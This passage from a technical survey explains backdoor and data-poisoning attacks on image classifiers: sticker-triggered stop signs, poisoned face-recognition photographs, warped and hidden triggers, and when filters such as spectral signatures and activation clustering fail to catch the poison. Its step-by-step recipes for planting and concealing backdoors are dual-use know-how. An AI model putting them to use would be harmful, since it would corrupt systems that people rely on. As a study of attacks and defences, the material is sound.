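In some problems the capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum give the example of flat decision boundaries through the origin, with ordinary data that fill a convex region and leave no gaps. Any such boundary that mislabels a triggered input also mislabels some ordinary inputs near it. But this rules out only backdoors that leave clean accuracy unchanged, and a real attacker can accept a small loss.

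An imperfect backdoor is possible even when the data have no gaps. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analysed simple classifiers on data that vary in many directions and found that a trigger works best along the direction in which ordinary data vary least. A feature that is always zero is the extreme case. The less a feature varies in the clean data, the less a change in its weight affects the model's output on those data.

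Flynn and colleagues also found that a stronger trigger in the training data can weaken the attack. An attacker can make the trigger as strong as they like in the poisoned images, but its strength may be limited when the model is in use, for example by the size of a sticker. Suppose the stickers in the training photographs register as 10 instead of 1. A weight of 1.2 is then enough to raise the poisoned scores by 12, so training does little to increase it further. A real sticker, which registers as 1, adds only 1.2 and leaves most labels unchanged. In an 18-layer network trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, the attack success rate rose to a peak as the training trigger got stronger and then fell, while clean accuracy increased.

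In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their attacker needs to know the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and the training settings, but not the individual training examples. They also proved a general form of the sticker example: if the clean data are zero along the trigger's direction, the poisoned linear model and the clean one agree on every clean input.

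The single example has to be extreme, though. For a linear classifier, the strength the proof requires grows with the size of the training set. Peinemann and colleagues found that much weaker examples were enough on real datasets, but they didn't examine whether a filter for unusual data would catch them.

### Road signs

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used a network that finds road signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop, speed limit or warning signs. They used an American dataset of 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. The researchers added them digitally and scaled them in proportion to the sign, but didn't tilt them to match its angle. They then trained three networks, one per trigger, to classify stop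 signs with the trigger as speed limit signs.

| Accuracy (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| *Triggered stop signs read as speed limits* | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

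All three backdoors worked more than 90% of the time. The backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean signs was close to that of the honestly trained network, and slightly higher for the flower backdoor, so Gu and colleagues concluded that they would pass validation.

However, the bomb network's accuracy on speed limit signs was 76.3%, 12 points below the honest network's, while its average accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The published average is 87.1%, but the plain mean of the three class accuracies is 85.4%, so the published average is probably taken over all test images, which gives less weight to the rarer signs. The poisoned photographs showed signs that looked like stop signs but were labeled as speed limits, the attack's target class. This may have made speed limit signs harder for the network to distinguish, but Gu and colleagues don't discuss the drop.

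A customer who required, say, 80% accuracy in each class would have rejected the bomb network and accepted the other two. Setting such a threshold is difficult, though, because the customer has no clean version of the network to compare against and doesn't know how hard each class is to recognize.

The researchers also trained networks to give triggered signs a random wrong label. One such network classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square correctly. Guessing among three classes would give about 33%, so the network must still have distinguished the signs in order to output a different label. The honest network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the yellow square was added, so the square itself accounts for only a small part of the effect.

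All these triggers existed only in edited images. To try a real one, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A network trained on images with pasted squares can therefore respond to a real piece of paper, though a single photograph is little evidence of how reliably it would do so at other distances, in other weather or from a moving car.

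Later experiments reproduced the basic result on ImageNet, a much larger problem. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a BadNets attack as a baseline for their own method. The BadNets attack succeeded on 99.11% of triggered images. The 50-layer network's clean accuracy was 76.46%, compared with 76.74% without the attack. This drop was smaller than in two of the three road sign networks.

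### Neurons that respond to the trigger

The linear example takes the trigger feature as given. A real network receives only pixels and has to compute that feature itself, so Gu and colleagues looked for it inside their networks.

The first layer of an image network contains filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image to detect local patterns such as edges. In the digit networks, some of these filters appeared to detect only the trigger. The road sign networks had no such filters in their first layer. Gu and colleagues suggested that these networks build up a detector over several layers because road signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger had no visible effect on the average activity of the other neurons.

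These neurons correspond to *t* in the linear example. They output roughly zero on clean images, so the weights from them to the final answer hardly affect clean accuracy. When the sticker appears, they activate, and those weights change the label. Unlike the trigger on the digits, the sticker doesn't have to occupy pixels that are dark in every clean image, because a neuron can respond to a combination of colour, shape and position that ordinary photographs rarely contain, even if each part is common.

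This ability to form new detectors also makes backdoors cheaper to plant, according to Seddik and Seddik (2026) in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* They compared a linear model, whose features stay fixed during training, with a single neuron tuned to a direction in the data. The poisoned examples favour the direction of the trigger itself. For a given attack success rate, the trigger strength α that the attacker needs depends on the poisoning rate π as

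$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\; \text{(fixed features)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\; \text{(learned feature)}.$$

With 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the attacker would need a trigger 10 times as strong against fixed features but only about 3.2 times as strong against a learned feature. In both cases, a small amount of poison has almost no effect on clean accuracy. The calculation assumes a perfectly tuned neuron. When Seddik and Seddik trained the neuron's direction as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. In their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate tested.

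Lee and colleagues found similar specialization in their ImageNet network. They identified the four channels (groups of neurons sharing a filter) that contributed most to the attacker's label on triggered images, then measured how much the network used those channels on clean images. The four ranked at about the 20th percentile, so the network used most other channels more on clean images.

A backdoor doesn't require neurons dedicated to the trigger, although simple poisoning often produces them. Gu and colleagues suggested looking for backdoors among the neurons that clean images leave idle, but an attacker can evade this search. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes an attack that confines the activity from clean and triggered images to the same neurons. In a face recognition network attacked this way, about 84% of the neurons in the final convolutional layer were idle for both kinds of image.

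### From American to Swedish signs

In the Swedish experiment, Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the backdoored American network as a base model and retrains it to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract features, and trains new fully connected layers on clean Swedish photographs. The trigger neurons are in the layers the user keeps, so they should still respond to the sticker.

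They did, and the retrained network made more mistakes when the sticker was present. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A Swedish network built from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The sticker lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and by 2.5 points in the other. The backdoored network was more accurate on clean signs, so a user comparing the two on those signs alone would have picked it.

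This backdoor is much weaker than the original. Most signs with the trigger still got the right label, and the attacker could not choose which wrong label the others got, because the new layers had never learned to connect the trigger neurons with any particular label.

To strengthen the effect, the researchers multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons in the American network by a factor *k* before the user retrained it. The neurons then responded more strongly to the sticker.

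| Swedish network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored, *k* = 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| Backdoored, *k* = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| Backdoored, *k* = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| Backdoored, *k* = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| Backdoored, *k* = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Amplification made the backdoor more damaging but also easier to notice, because it lowered clean accuracy too. At *k* = 100, accuracy on clean signs was 13.3 points below that of the honestly trained network, which a user would probably find unacceptable. A factor of 10 looks like the best choice for the attacker, because clean accuracy was only 1.4 points below the honestly trained network's and the trigger still brought accuracy below 50%.

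BadNets says in its abstract that the trigger caused an average drop in accuracy of 25%, and its results section links this figure to *k* = 20. Gu and colleagues don't say which two numbers they compared. The closest match is the difference of 25.1 points between the honest network (70.2%) and the *k* = 20 network (45.1%) on the same triggered signs. Within the *k* = 20 network, the trigger lowered accuracy by 23.2 points, from 68.3% to 45.1%. The gap between the honest network on clean signs and the *k* = 20 network on triggered signs is 27.6 points.

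That comparison is reasonable because it excludes the damage a sticker does to any network. But the abstract doesn't mention the amplification, and without it the same subtraction gives only 8.6 points. The paper also reports a 3% drop in clean accuracy, which is harder to reconstruct, since accuracy fell 4.4 points, from the honest network's 72.7% to 68.3%.

This kind of attack depends on people downloading models without checking their source. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular online collection with 39 models. Anyone who could edit its wiki could add a model or change a download link. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, lets users check that a download matches the published version, but 22 listings had none. One widely used model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The researchers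 recommended that repositories require digital signatures. Signatures prevent a stranger from replacing a clean model, but don't protect users if the original trainer planted the backdoor.

### What survives retraining

Later researchers disagreed about how serious a threat the Swedish result is. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *Regula Sub-rosa* that transfer learning, the retraining of a downloaded model for a new task, completely disrupts ordinary backdoors. They were referring to backdoors with a particular target class, which connect the trigger to a label in the final layer. The user replaces that layer during transfer learning. The Swedish experiment is consistent with this, since the retrained model kept a tendency to make mistakes but not to output a chosen label.

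Yao and colleagues then designed a backdoor that does keep its target. Suppose an attacker wants a company's face recognition system to identify anyone with a certain mark as one particular employee. The attacker collects photographs of the employee and retrains a public face recognition network to recognize them. The attacker then adjusts the trigger and the network's weights until any face with the mark produces nearly the same internal representation as the employee's face, removes the employee from the list of output labels, and publishes the network.

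Testing the network's outputs at this point can't reveal the backdoor, because the target label doesn't exist until the company adds the employee's photographs and trains a new final layer. That layer learns to connect the employee's representation with the employee's name, and a face with the mark produces the same representation. Poison Frogs also matched representations, but it altered one image and kept the network fixed, whereas this attack alters the network so that many images match.

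The attack worked on models that recognise road signs, irises and politicians' faces. It depends on the user leaving the relevant layers unchanged, and Yao and colleagues assumed that users would follow the attacker's published advice about which layers to freeze. Of the four defences they tried, only retraining more layers disrupted the backdoor, and this may reduce accuracy.

More extensive retraining can remove an ordinary BadNets backdoor too. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet network on 1% of the clean data, the attack success rate fell from 99.11% to 0.7%, but clean accuracy also fell from 76.46% to 52.5%.

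Distillation worked better. In this method, a developer trains a new "student" network to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". A smaller student trained on clean images to imitate the backdoored network had an attack success rate of 0.11%. Its clean accuracy was 70.97%, slightly higher than the 70.5% of a student whose teacher had no backdoor. The backdoor disappeared because, as in the linear example, *t* is always 0 on clean images, so the student is never trained on the teacher's outputs when *t* is 1.

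Because clean data does not contain the trigger, a validation test misses the backdoor, but the backdoor also cannot spread through clean data. Lee and colleagues got around this by choosing trigger patterns that a few per cent of ordinary images already contained and relabelling those images. More than 96% of attacks still succeeded against the student, but the teacher's accuracy on clean data fell by 2.1 or 3.6 points, depending on the kind of pattern, compared with 0.3 points for the ordinary BadNets attack.

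## Face recognition trained from scratch on poisoned photographs

The attacker in the BadNets experiments trained the model and chose the labels, the settings and the final weights. The attacker described by Chen and colleagues can only slip a few labelled photographs into the training set of a face recognition system, which the victim then trains. This attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or weights and hasn't seen any of the other training photographs. Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider, such as a member of a data collection team, who wants an office door camera to recognise an outsider as an employee with access to most rooms.

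The experiment used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The simulated attacker made the poisoned photographs from images outside the training set, without using the victim's data. The victim trained a nine-layer network called DeepID from random weights. When trained without poison, the network recognised 97.83% of the test photographs.

### One face or a pattern anyone can wear

In the simpler attack, the trigger is a single photograph, for example of the attacker's own face. The attacker makes five copies with slight random noise and labels them all with the employee's name. The five copies were less than 0.001% of the data. In each of ten trials, the trained network gave the employee's name to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

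This attack is close to targeted poisoning, because it affects one face fixed in advance. The attacker also controls the labels, which makes this the easy version that Shafahi and colleagues ruled out. The test images were all copies of one photograph, so the result doesn't show that the network would misidentify the same person photographed on another day.

The trigger in the second attack is a pattern, such as a cartoon or a pair of glasses, that can be combined with any face. This attack needs more poisoned photographs than the first because the network has to learn to respond to the pattern whoever is in the picture.

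### Blending a pattern into a photograph

One way to add a pattern *k* to a photograph *x* is to mix the two, pixel by pixel:

$$\Pi_\alpha(k, x) = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha) x$$

The blend ratio α sets the pattern's strength. If a pixel has the value 200 in the photograph and 50 in the pattern, a ratio of 0.1 changes it to 185. The attacker can use a low ratio in the training data, which somebody might inspect, and a higher one when using the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a pattern of random coloured pixels. At a ratio of 0.2 the cartoon was visible as a watermark, while the random pattern was still hard to notice.

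| Pattern | α in training | Poisoned photographs | Success at α = 0.1 | Success at α = 0.2 | Success at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | – |
| Random | 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| Random | 0.1 | 577 | 27.96% | 85.92% | 99.87% |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Random | 0.2 | 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |

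A stronger pattern in training didn't always make the attack more successful. With 577 poisoned photographs and a faint random pattern at test time (α = 0.1), the attack worked 27.96% of the time when the training pattern was also at α = 0.1, but only 6.80% when it was at α = 0.2. This fits the later finding by Flynn and colleagues that training with a strong trigger can leave a model less sensitive to a weak one.

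The 115 poisoned photographs were about 0.02% of the whole dataset, but this figure makes the attack look subtler than it was. The dataset averaged roughly 470 photographs per person, so 115 more would make up about a fifth of those labeled with the employee's name. That share mattered more than the share of the whole dataset because training drew the same number of photographs for each person in every pass.

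### Digital glasses and real glasses

Nobody can walk up to a door camera with a cartoon blended into the entire scene. Chen and colleagues therefore confined the pattern to the pixels that a pair of glasses would cover:

$$\Pi_\alpha(k,x)_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha k_{i,j} + (1-\alpha)x_{i,j} & \text{where the glasses cover the face} \\ x_{i,j} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

When the glasses were solid (α = 1) and medium-sized, 57 poisoned photographs were enough for a success rate of around 90%. The attacker could also use faint glasses in training (α = 0.2) and solid ones at test time. With 57 photographs, this worked more than 90% of the time for purple sunglasses but only 7.25% of the time for large black-framed reading glasses, which cover less of the face. With 577 photographs, every pair tested exceeded 90%. Different glasses of the same type never activated the backdoor.

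All these glasses were digital. For a physical test, the researchers photographed five people from five angles in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. They tested each person in turn, using the 20 photographs of the other four as poison. These were not enough alone, so the researchers also added as many as 180 digitally edited photographs.

Real glasses worked less well than digital ones. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned photographs, the attack succeeded on every test picture of two of the five people, but for the other three it stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned photographs. Reading glasses were less reliable still, although after 80 poisoned photographs at least one of each person's test pictures activated the backdoor. Each person had only five test pictures per pair of glasses, so one picture changes that person's success rate by 20 percentage points. The paper's headline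 figure of about 50 poisoned photographs for 90% success applies to the digital glasses.

Chen and colleagues also attacked VGG-Face, a network already trained on clean photographs, in a setting where the victim retrained only the last layer. Eleven photographs with the random pattern gave a success rate of 99.86%, while the cartoon needed 1,154 to reach 92.70%. Clean pretraining therefore made the cartoon harder to plant but the random pattern very easy.

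### Patch, functional and semantic triggers

Cinà and colleagues sort triggers into three types. A patch trigger replaces a small block of the input with a fixed pattern, like the yellow square on the stop signs. A functional trigger applies a mathematical operation such as blending to the input, often across the whole image. A semantic trigger is an object or property that could belong in the scene, such as sunglasses or a smile.

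Patches are easy to make and, as the BadNets experiments showed, very reliable. But every poisoned image contains the same conspicuous mark, so someone looking through the data may spot it.

Functional triggers are harder to see. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warped images instead of adding anything to them. They shifted the points of a coarse grid by small random amounts, smoothed the shifts across the image, and applied the same distortion to every triggered image. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 94.15%. They also explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to pick out the altered images among 50 road signs, half of them warped. The participants got 28.0% of the answers wrong overall and 38.6% wrong for the warped signs. The overall error was 7.4% for patches and at most 7.7% for any earlier trigger in the comparison.

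A backdoor triggered by warping takes more effort to plant. At first the networks learned to detect pixel-level traces of warping instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy for a detection tool to find. Nguyen and Tran corrected this by also training on images with other random warps and correct labels. Their attacker controls the training and alters about 30% of the examples, far more than an insider with 57 photographs could. The attacker also can't wear a warp, so they have to edit the image or show it on a screen. However, 96% of the attacks still worked when the researchers photographed a screen with a phone.

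Some functional triggers depend on the input. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which a second network generates a different trigger for each image. Defenders have no single pattern to look for, but the attacker has to train the second network and run it on every input.

Semantic triggers need no image editing when the attacker uses the backdoor and don't look out of place, but their reliability depends on the object. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven ordinary items, including stickers, sunglasses, a bandana and earrings. With 25% of the training data poisoned, six of the seven triggers worked at least 98% of the time on one network. The earrings worked only 69% of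 the time and reduced clean accuracy from 100% to 92%.

The earrings failed because they sit at the edge of the face, and face recognition networks rely mostly on the middle. Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, and the attack's success rate rose to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate to 81%.

Their attacks required poisoning 15% to 25% of the data, a much larger share than Chen's. The victim also fine-tuned an existing network on a few hundred photographs instead of training from scratch. In a harder test, the attacker could poison the photographs of only 10 of 75 people. Sunglasses still worked every time, but white tape worked only 68% of the time.

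The two studies differ on whether an attacker needs photographs of real objects. Chen and colleagues found that edited photographs alone were not enough for their physical attack. Wenger and colleagues found that digitally added sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well as real ones in the poisoned data, even when the person at the camera wore the real item. The share of data poisoned may explain the difference, since Wenger's attacker could control up to 40% of the data. More varied editing can help when that share is small. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021), simulating physical conditions in the poisoned images raised the attack's success rate on a face recognition network from under 11% to 82%, with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

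### Spectral signatures

Unlike the customer in BadNets, the victim here has the poisoned examples and can try to remove them, but the simple checks that Chen and colleagues tried didn't work. Counting the photographs under each name didn't expose the poison, because the counts already varied widely. Discarding the 5% of images that differed most from the average image removed none of the poison in either attack tested.

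That second check compared raw pixels, in which a small trigger makes little difference. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compared the network's internal representations instead. Training should amplify the trigger there, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
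2. For each label, collect the representations *R*(*x*ᵢ) of all the examples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction *v* in which these representations vary most.
4. Give each example an outlier score, the square of its distance from the average along that direction: $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

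The method works if poisoned examples cause most of the variation along *v*. Suppose a share ε of the images labelled "bird" are really aeroplanes with a trigger, and let Δ be the difference between the average representations of the two groups. The covariance of the mixture, which measures its spread in every direction, is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

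The last term adds spread along the line between the two averages. If it is large enough compared with the natural variation among birds, *v* will point roughly along that line and the aeroplanes will get high scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the groups can be reliably separated if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. When 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart. At 1%, roughly the share of Chen's five noisy photographs in an average class, the required distance is 24.5σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may also work at shorter distances.

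On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, the researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with small triggers. In one test, they labelled aeroplanes with a single grey pixel as birds. With 500 such images, the backdoor worked 89.8% of the time. The filter removed all but seven, and retraining cut its success rate to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. With 250, the filter missed 57, but the rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

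The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method removes one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 500, it would discard 750 of the 5,000 images in each unpoisoned class.

### Activation clustering

In the same year, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the face recognition study, published *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). Their method looks for two groups within each class instead of one unusual direction. They also began by training a network on the suspect data. They then took the activations of its last hidden layer for every example, separated them by label, compressed each set to ten dimensions, and used the *k*-means algorithm to split each class into two clusters. A real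 speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker may both get the label "speed limit", but the network reaches that answer through different features, so the two should end up in different clusters.

The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. One clue is their relative size. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and the most uneven split was 70/30, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15. This test assumes that the attacker can add only a limited amount of poison. A more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. The new network should classify most genuine speed limit signs as speed limits and the poisoned examples as stop signs.

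With 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering method separated clean from poisoned handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on road signs or film reviews. The trigger in the reviews was a made-up signature, "travelerthehorse", at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative. It appeared among the most characteristic words of the smaller cluster. The team also repaired a digit network by correcting the labels of the poisoned examples and continuing the training. For a network trained on 33% poisoned data, this reduced the error on a mix of clean and triggered test digits from about a third to under 2%.

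### Where the filters fail

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both need poisoned and clean examples to produce different representations. That difference largely disappeared when Wenger and colleagues tested the methods on photographs with physical triggers. Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the object, and removing them lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. Activation clustering found 41% to 54% on average, but also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs. Clean and triggered faces activated many of the same neurons. Wenger and colleagues suggest this is because the network already represents ordinary objects such as sunglasses but has to learn a new feature for an artificial pattern.

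Warping also defeated spectral signatures. When Nguyen and Tran mixed 1,172 warped images with 5,000 clean ones, the scores of the two groups overlapped completely. The method does badly against clean-label poisoning too. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the researchers specified which class to search.

Detection results for subtle patches are mixed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as a case where clean and poisoned representations don't separate well, but Tran and colleagues removed most images with such triggers from the same dataset.

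Abbasi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that these filters work against many mislabelled, patch-style poisons, but that older data-cleaning methods struggle when the trigger changes with each image. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports 40 runs on public image datasets with artificial poison. In one configuration, spectral signatures ranked poisoned images above clean ones only slightly more often than chance, and the researchers could not explain why. In one run, removing only the images that both filters flagged caught less of the poison than clustering alone, and no fewer clean images were wrongly flagged. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to evade the filters.

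Newer filters also struggle with attacks built to evade them. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested three filters on poisoned pairs of images and captions. Two caught 86% to 89% of the poison from older attacks, and the third caught roughly 60% to 70%. The paper's own attack evaded the filters best because its poisoned pairs closely resembled clean ones. The attack also worked 97% to 100% of the time against strong defences that change the training procedure instead of filtering the data.

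## Fine-tuning on poisoned images that never show the trigger

Anyone who inspected Chen's poisoned photographs could have noticed the same glasses on many different faces, all labelled with one employee's name. Both the trigger and the wrong labels reveal such an attack. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that inspection takes little work. They placed 100 mislabelled images with a trigger among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and ranked the whole set by that classifier's loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whose labels were clearly wrong.

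In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash made the poisoned images harder to spot by giving them correct labels and leaving out the trigger. The victim downloads a public network, keeps its feature extractor fixed, and trains a new final layer on data that include the poison. As in Poison Frogs, the attacker knows the feature extractor.

### How the poisoned images stand in for the trigger

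Suppose the attacker wants the victim's model to label any dog with a small coloured patch as a ship. Dogs are the source class and ships the target class. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker pastes the patch onto photographs of dogs and keeps these images private.
2. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of some ship photographs until the feature extractor gives them nearly the same representations as the patched dogs.
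3. The victim collects the altered ships, which still look like ships and carry the label "ship", and trains the final layer.
4. The attacker pastes the patch onto a new photograph of a dog, and the model labels it "ship".

For a single poisoned image **p**, made from a ship photograph **b**, the second stage solves

$$\mathbf{p} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}} \; \|\phi(\mathbf{x}) - \phi(\mathbf{s} \oplus \tau)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon,$$

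where **s** is a dog photograph, τ the patch and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value, usually 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is the feature collision from Poison Frogs with a patched dog as the target, and with a fixed limit on the pixel changes instead of a penalty for them.

A poisoned image made this way might only fool the model about that same dog with the patch in that same place. Saha and colleagues therefore replaced the single target with a varying set of triggered images:

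$$\min_{\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_K} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\phi(\mathbf{p}_k) - \phi(\mathbf{s}_{a(k)} \oplus \tau)\|_2^2.$$

At each step of the optimisation, they drew new dog photographs, put the patch at random positions, and paired each of the K poisoned images with a patched dog whose representation was close to its own. The function *a* records the pairing. Because the dogs keep changing, the poisoned images move towards the region that patched dogs in general occupy rather than towards any one dog. When the final layer shifts its boundary to put the poisoned images on the "ship" side, many patched dogs that the attacker has never seen end up on that side too.

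The victim's final layer receives only the representation of each image. If the collision were perfect, an altered ship image labelled "ship" would therefore have exactly the same effect on that layer as an ordinary BadNets poison, such as a patched dog image labelled "ship".

### Results with a fixed feature extractor

Saha and colleagues tested the attack on AlexNet, an older image network, with ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, they trained the final layer to tell the two classes apart, using 800 clean images of each and 100 poisoned images. The patch covered less than 2% of the test image and appeared at random positions.

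Poisoning lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.2% on clean images and from 98.7% to 43.7% on source-class images with the patch. There were only two classes, so every error on the patched images produced the attacker's label, and the attack success rate was 56.3%. On CIFAR-10, with 800 poisoned images, the success rate was 81.8% and accuracy on clean images was 97.1%. The CIFAR-10 test was easier for the attacker in one respect, because the patch always appeared in the same corner and covered about 6% of the image.

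They also compared the attack with BadNets on the ImageNet pairs, using the same number of poisoned images for each.

| Poisoned images | Clean accuracy (%) | Hidden trigger success (%) | BadNets success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.8 | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| 100 | 98.2 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| 200 | 97.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| 400 | 96.1 | 78.6 | 77.7 |

Hiding the trigger and keeping the labels correct made the attack at most five percentage points less effective, a small difference compared with the variation between pairs of classes. But the attack used a lot of poison. One hundred poisoned images made up 11% of the images labelled with the target class, and 400 made up a third.

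The patch is meant to work on only one source class, so the backdoor is also narrower than the formula for a general backdoor suggests. In a 20-class test with 400 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time when the attacker picked a single source class, but 30.7% when the patch had to work on every class. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Saha and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of the source images, which a small set of poisoned images can't represent. The fixed extractor probably contributes too. The BadNets networks developed neurons that responded to the sticker on any sign, but a frozen network can't develop new ones, so it still represents a patched dog largely as a dog. A larger patch changes the representation more, and in the two-class test, doubling the patch's width raised the success rate from 56.3% to 88.2%.

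### When the victim retrains more layers

AlexNet ends in three fully connected layers. To test the attack against a victim who retrains all three, Saha and colleagues computed the collision in the last convolutional layer, which comes before them. The attack succeeded 49.6% of the time when the victim trained only the final layer and 35.4% when the victim trained all three from random weights. Clean accuracy was about 98% in both cases.

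The convolutional layers stayed fixed throughout, so retraining didn't undo the collision. The decline probably occurred because the collision was never exact. A single new layer can only draw a flat boundary through the representations it receives. Three new layers can amplify the small remaining differences between an altered ship and a patched dog, so they can classify the altered ship correctly without changing how they classify patched dogs. Retraining the convolutional layers too can undo the collision itself, as it did in the Poison Frogs experiment. Cinà and colleagues therefore limit the hidden-trigger attack to victims who leave the feature extractor unchanged.

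Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the CIFAR-10 attack and varied its conditions, running 100 trials under each. The attack succeeded 69% of the time on an AlexNet like the one used originally. When the attacker and the victim both used ResNet-18, a more modern network, the rate was 18%. When the attacker prepared the poison on AlexNet and the victim used ResNet-18, it was 2%.

They also criticised the original setup because the network had been pretrained on the same dataset the victim used for fine-tuning. When they used a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead, the attack succeeded 25% of the time. They present this as a fall from 69%, but the attack succeeded only 18% of the time with a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, so most of the fall seems to come from the change of network.

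### Training from scratch on images that are hard to classify

If the victim trains from scratch, there is no fixed feature extractor in which the attacker can arrange a collision. Turner's attack instead makes the victim's network learn the trigger during training. The poisoned images have correct labels and contain the trigger, though the attacker can make it faint.

Simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled images doesn't work well. When Turner and colleagues did this to 1,250 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in a class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise a bird by its wings and beak, so it could learn the label without relying on the trigger.

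The linear sticker example shows the size of this effect. With the logistic loss, a photograph labelled "speed limit" that has a score of *s* pushes the sticker's weight up in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{s}}.$$

A mislabelled stop sign with a score of −4 pushes with a strength of 0.98. A real speed limit sign with a score of 4 pushes with a strength of 0.018, about 55 times less, because the classifier already gets it right. If the attacker alters that sign until its score is 0, the strength rises to 0.5.

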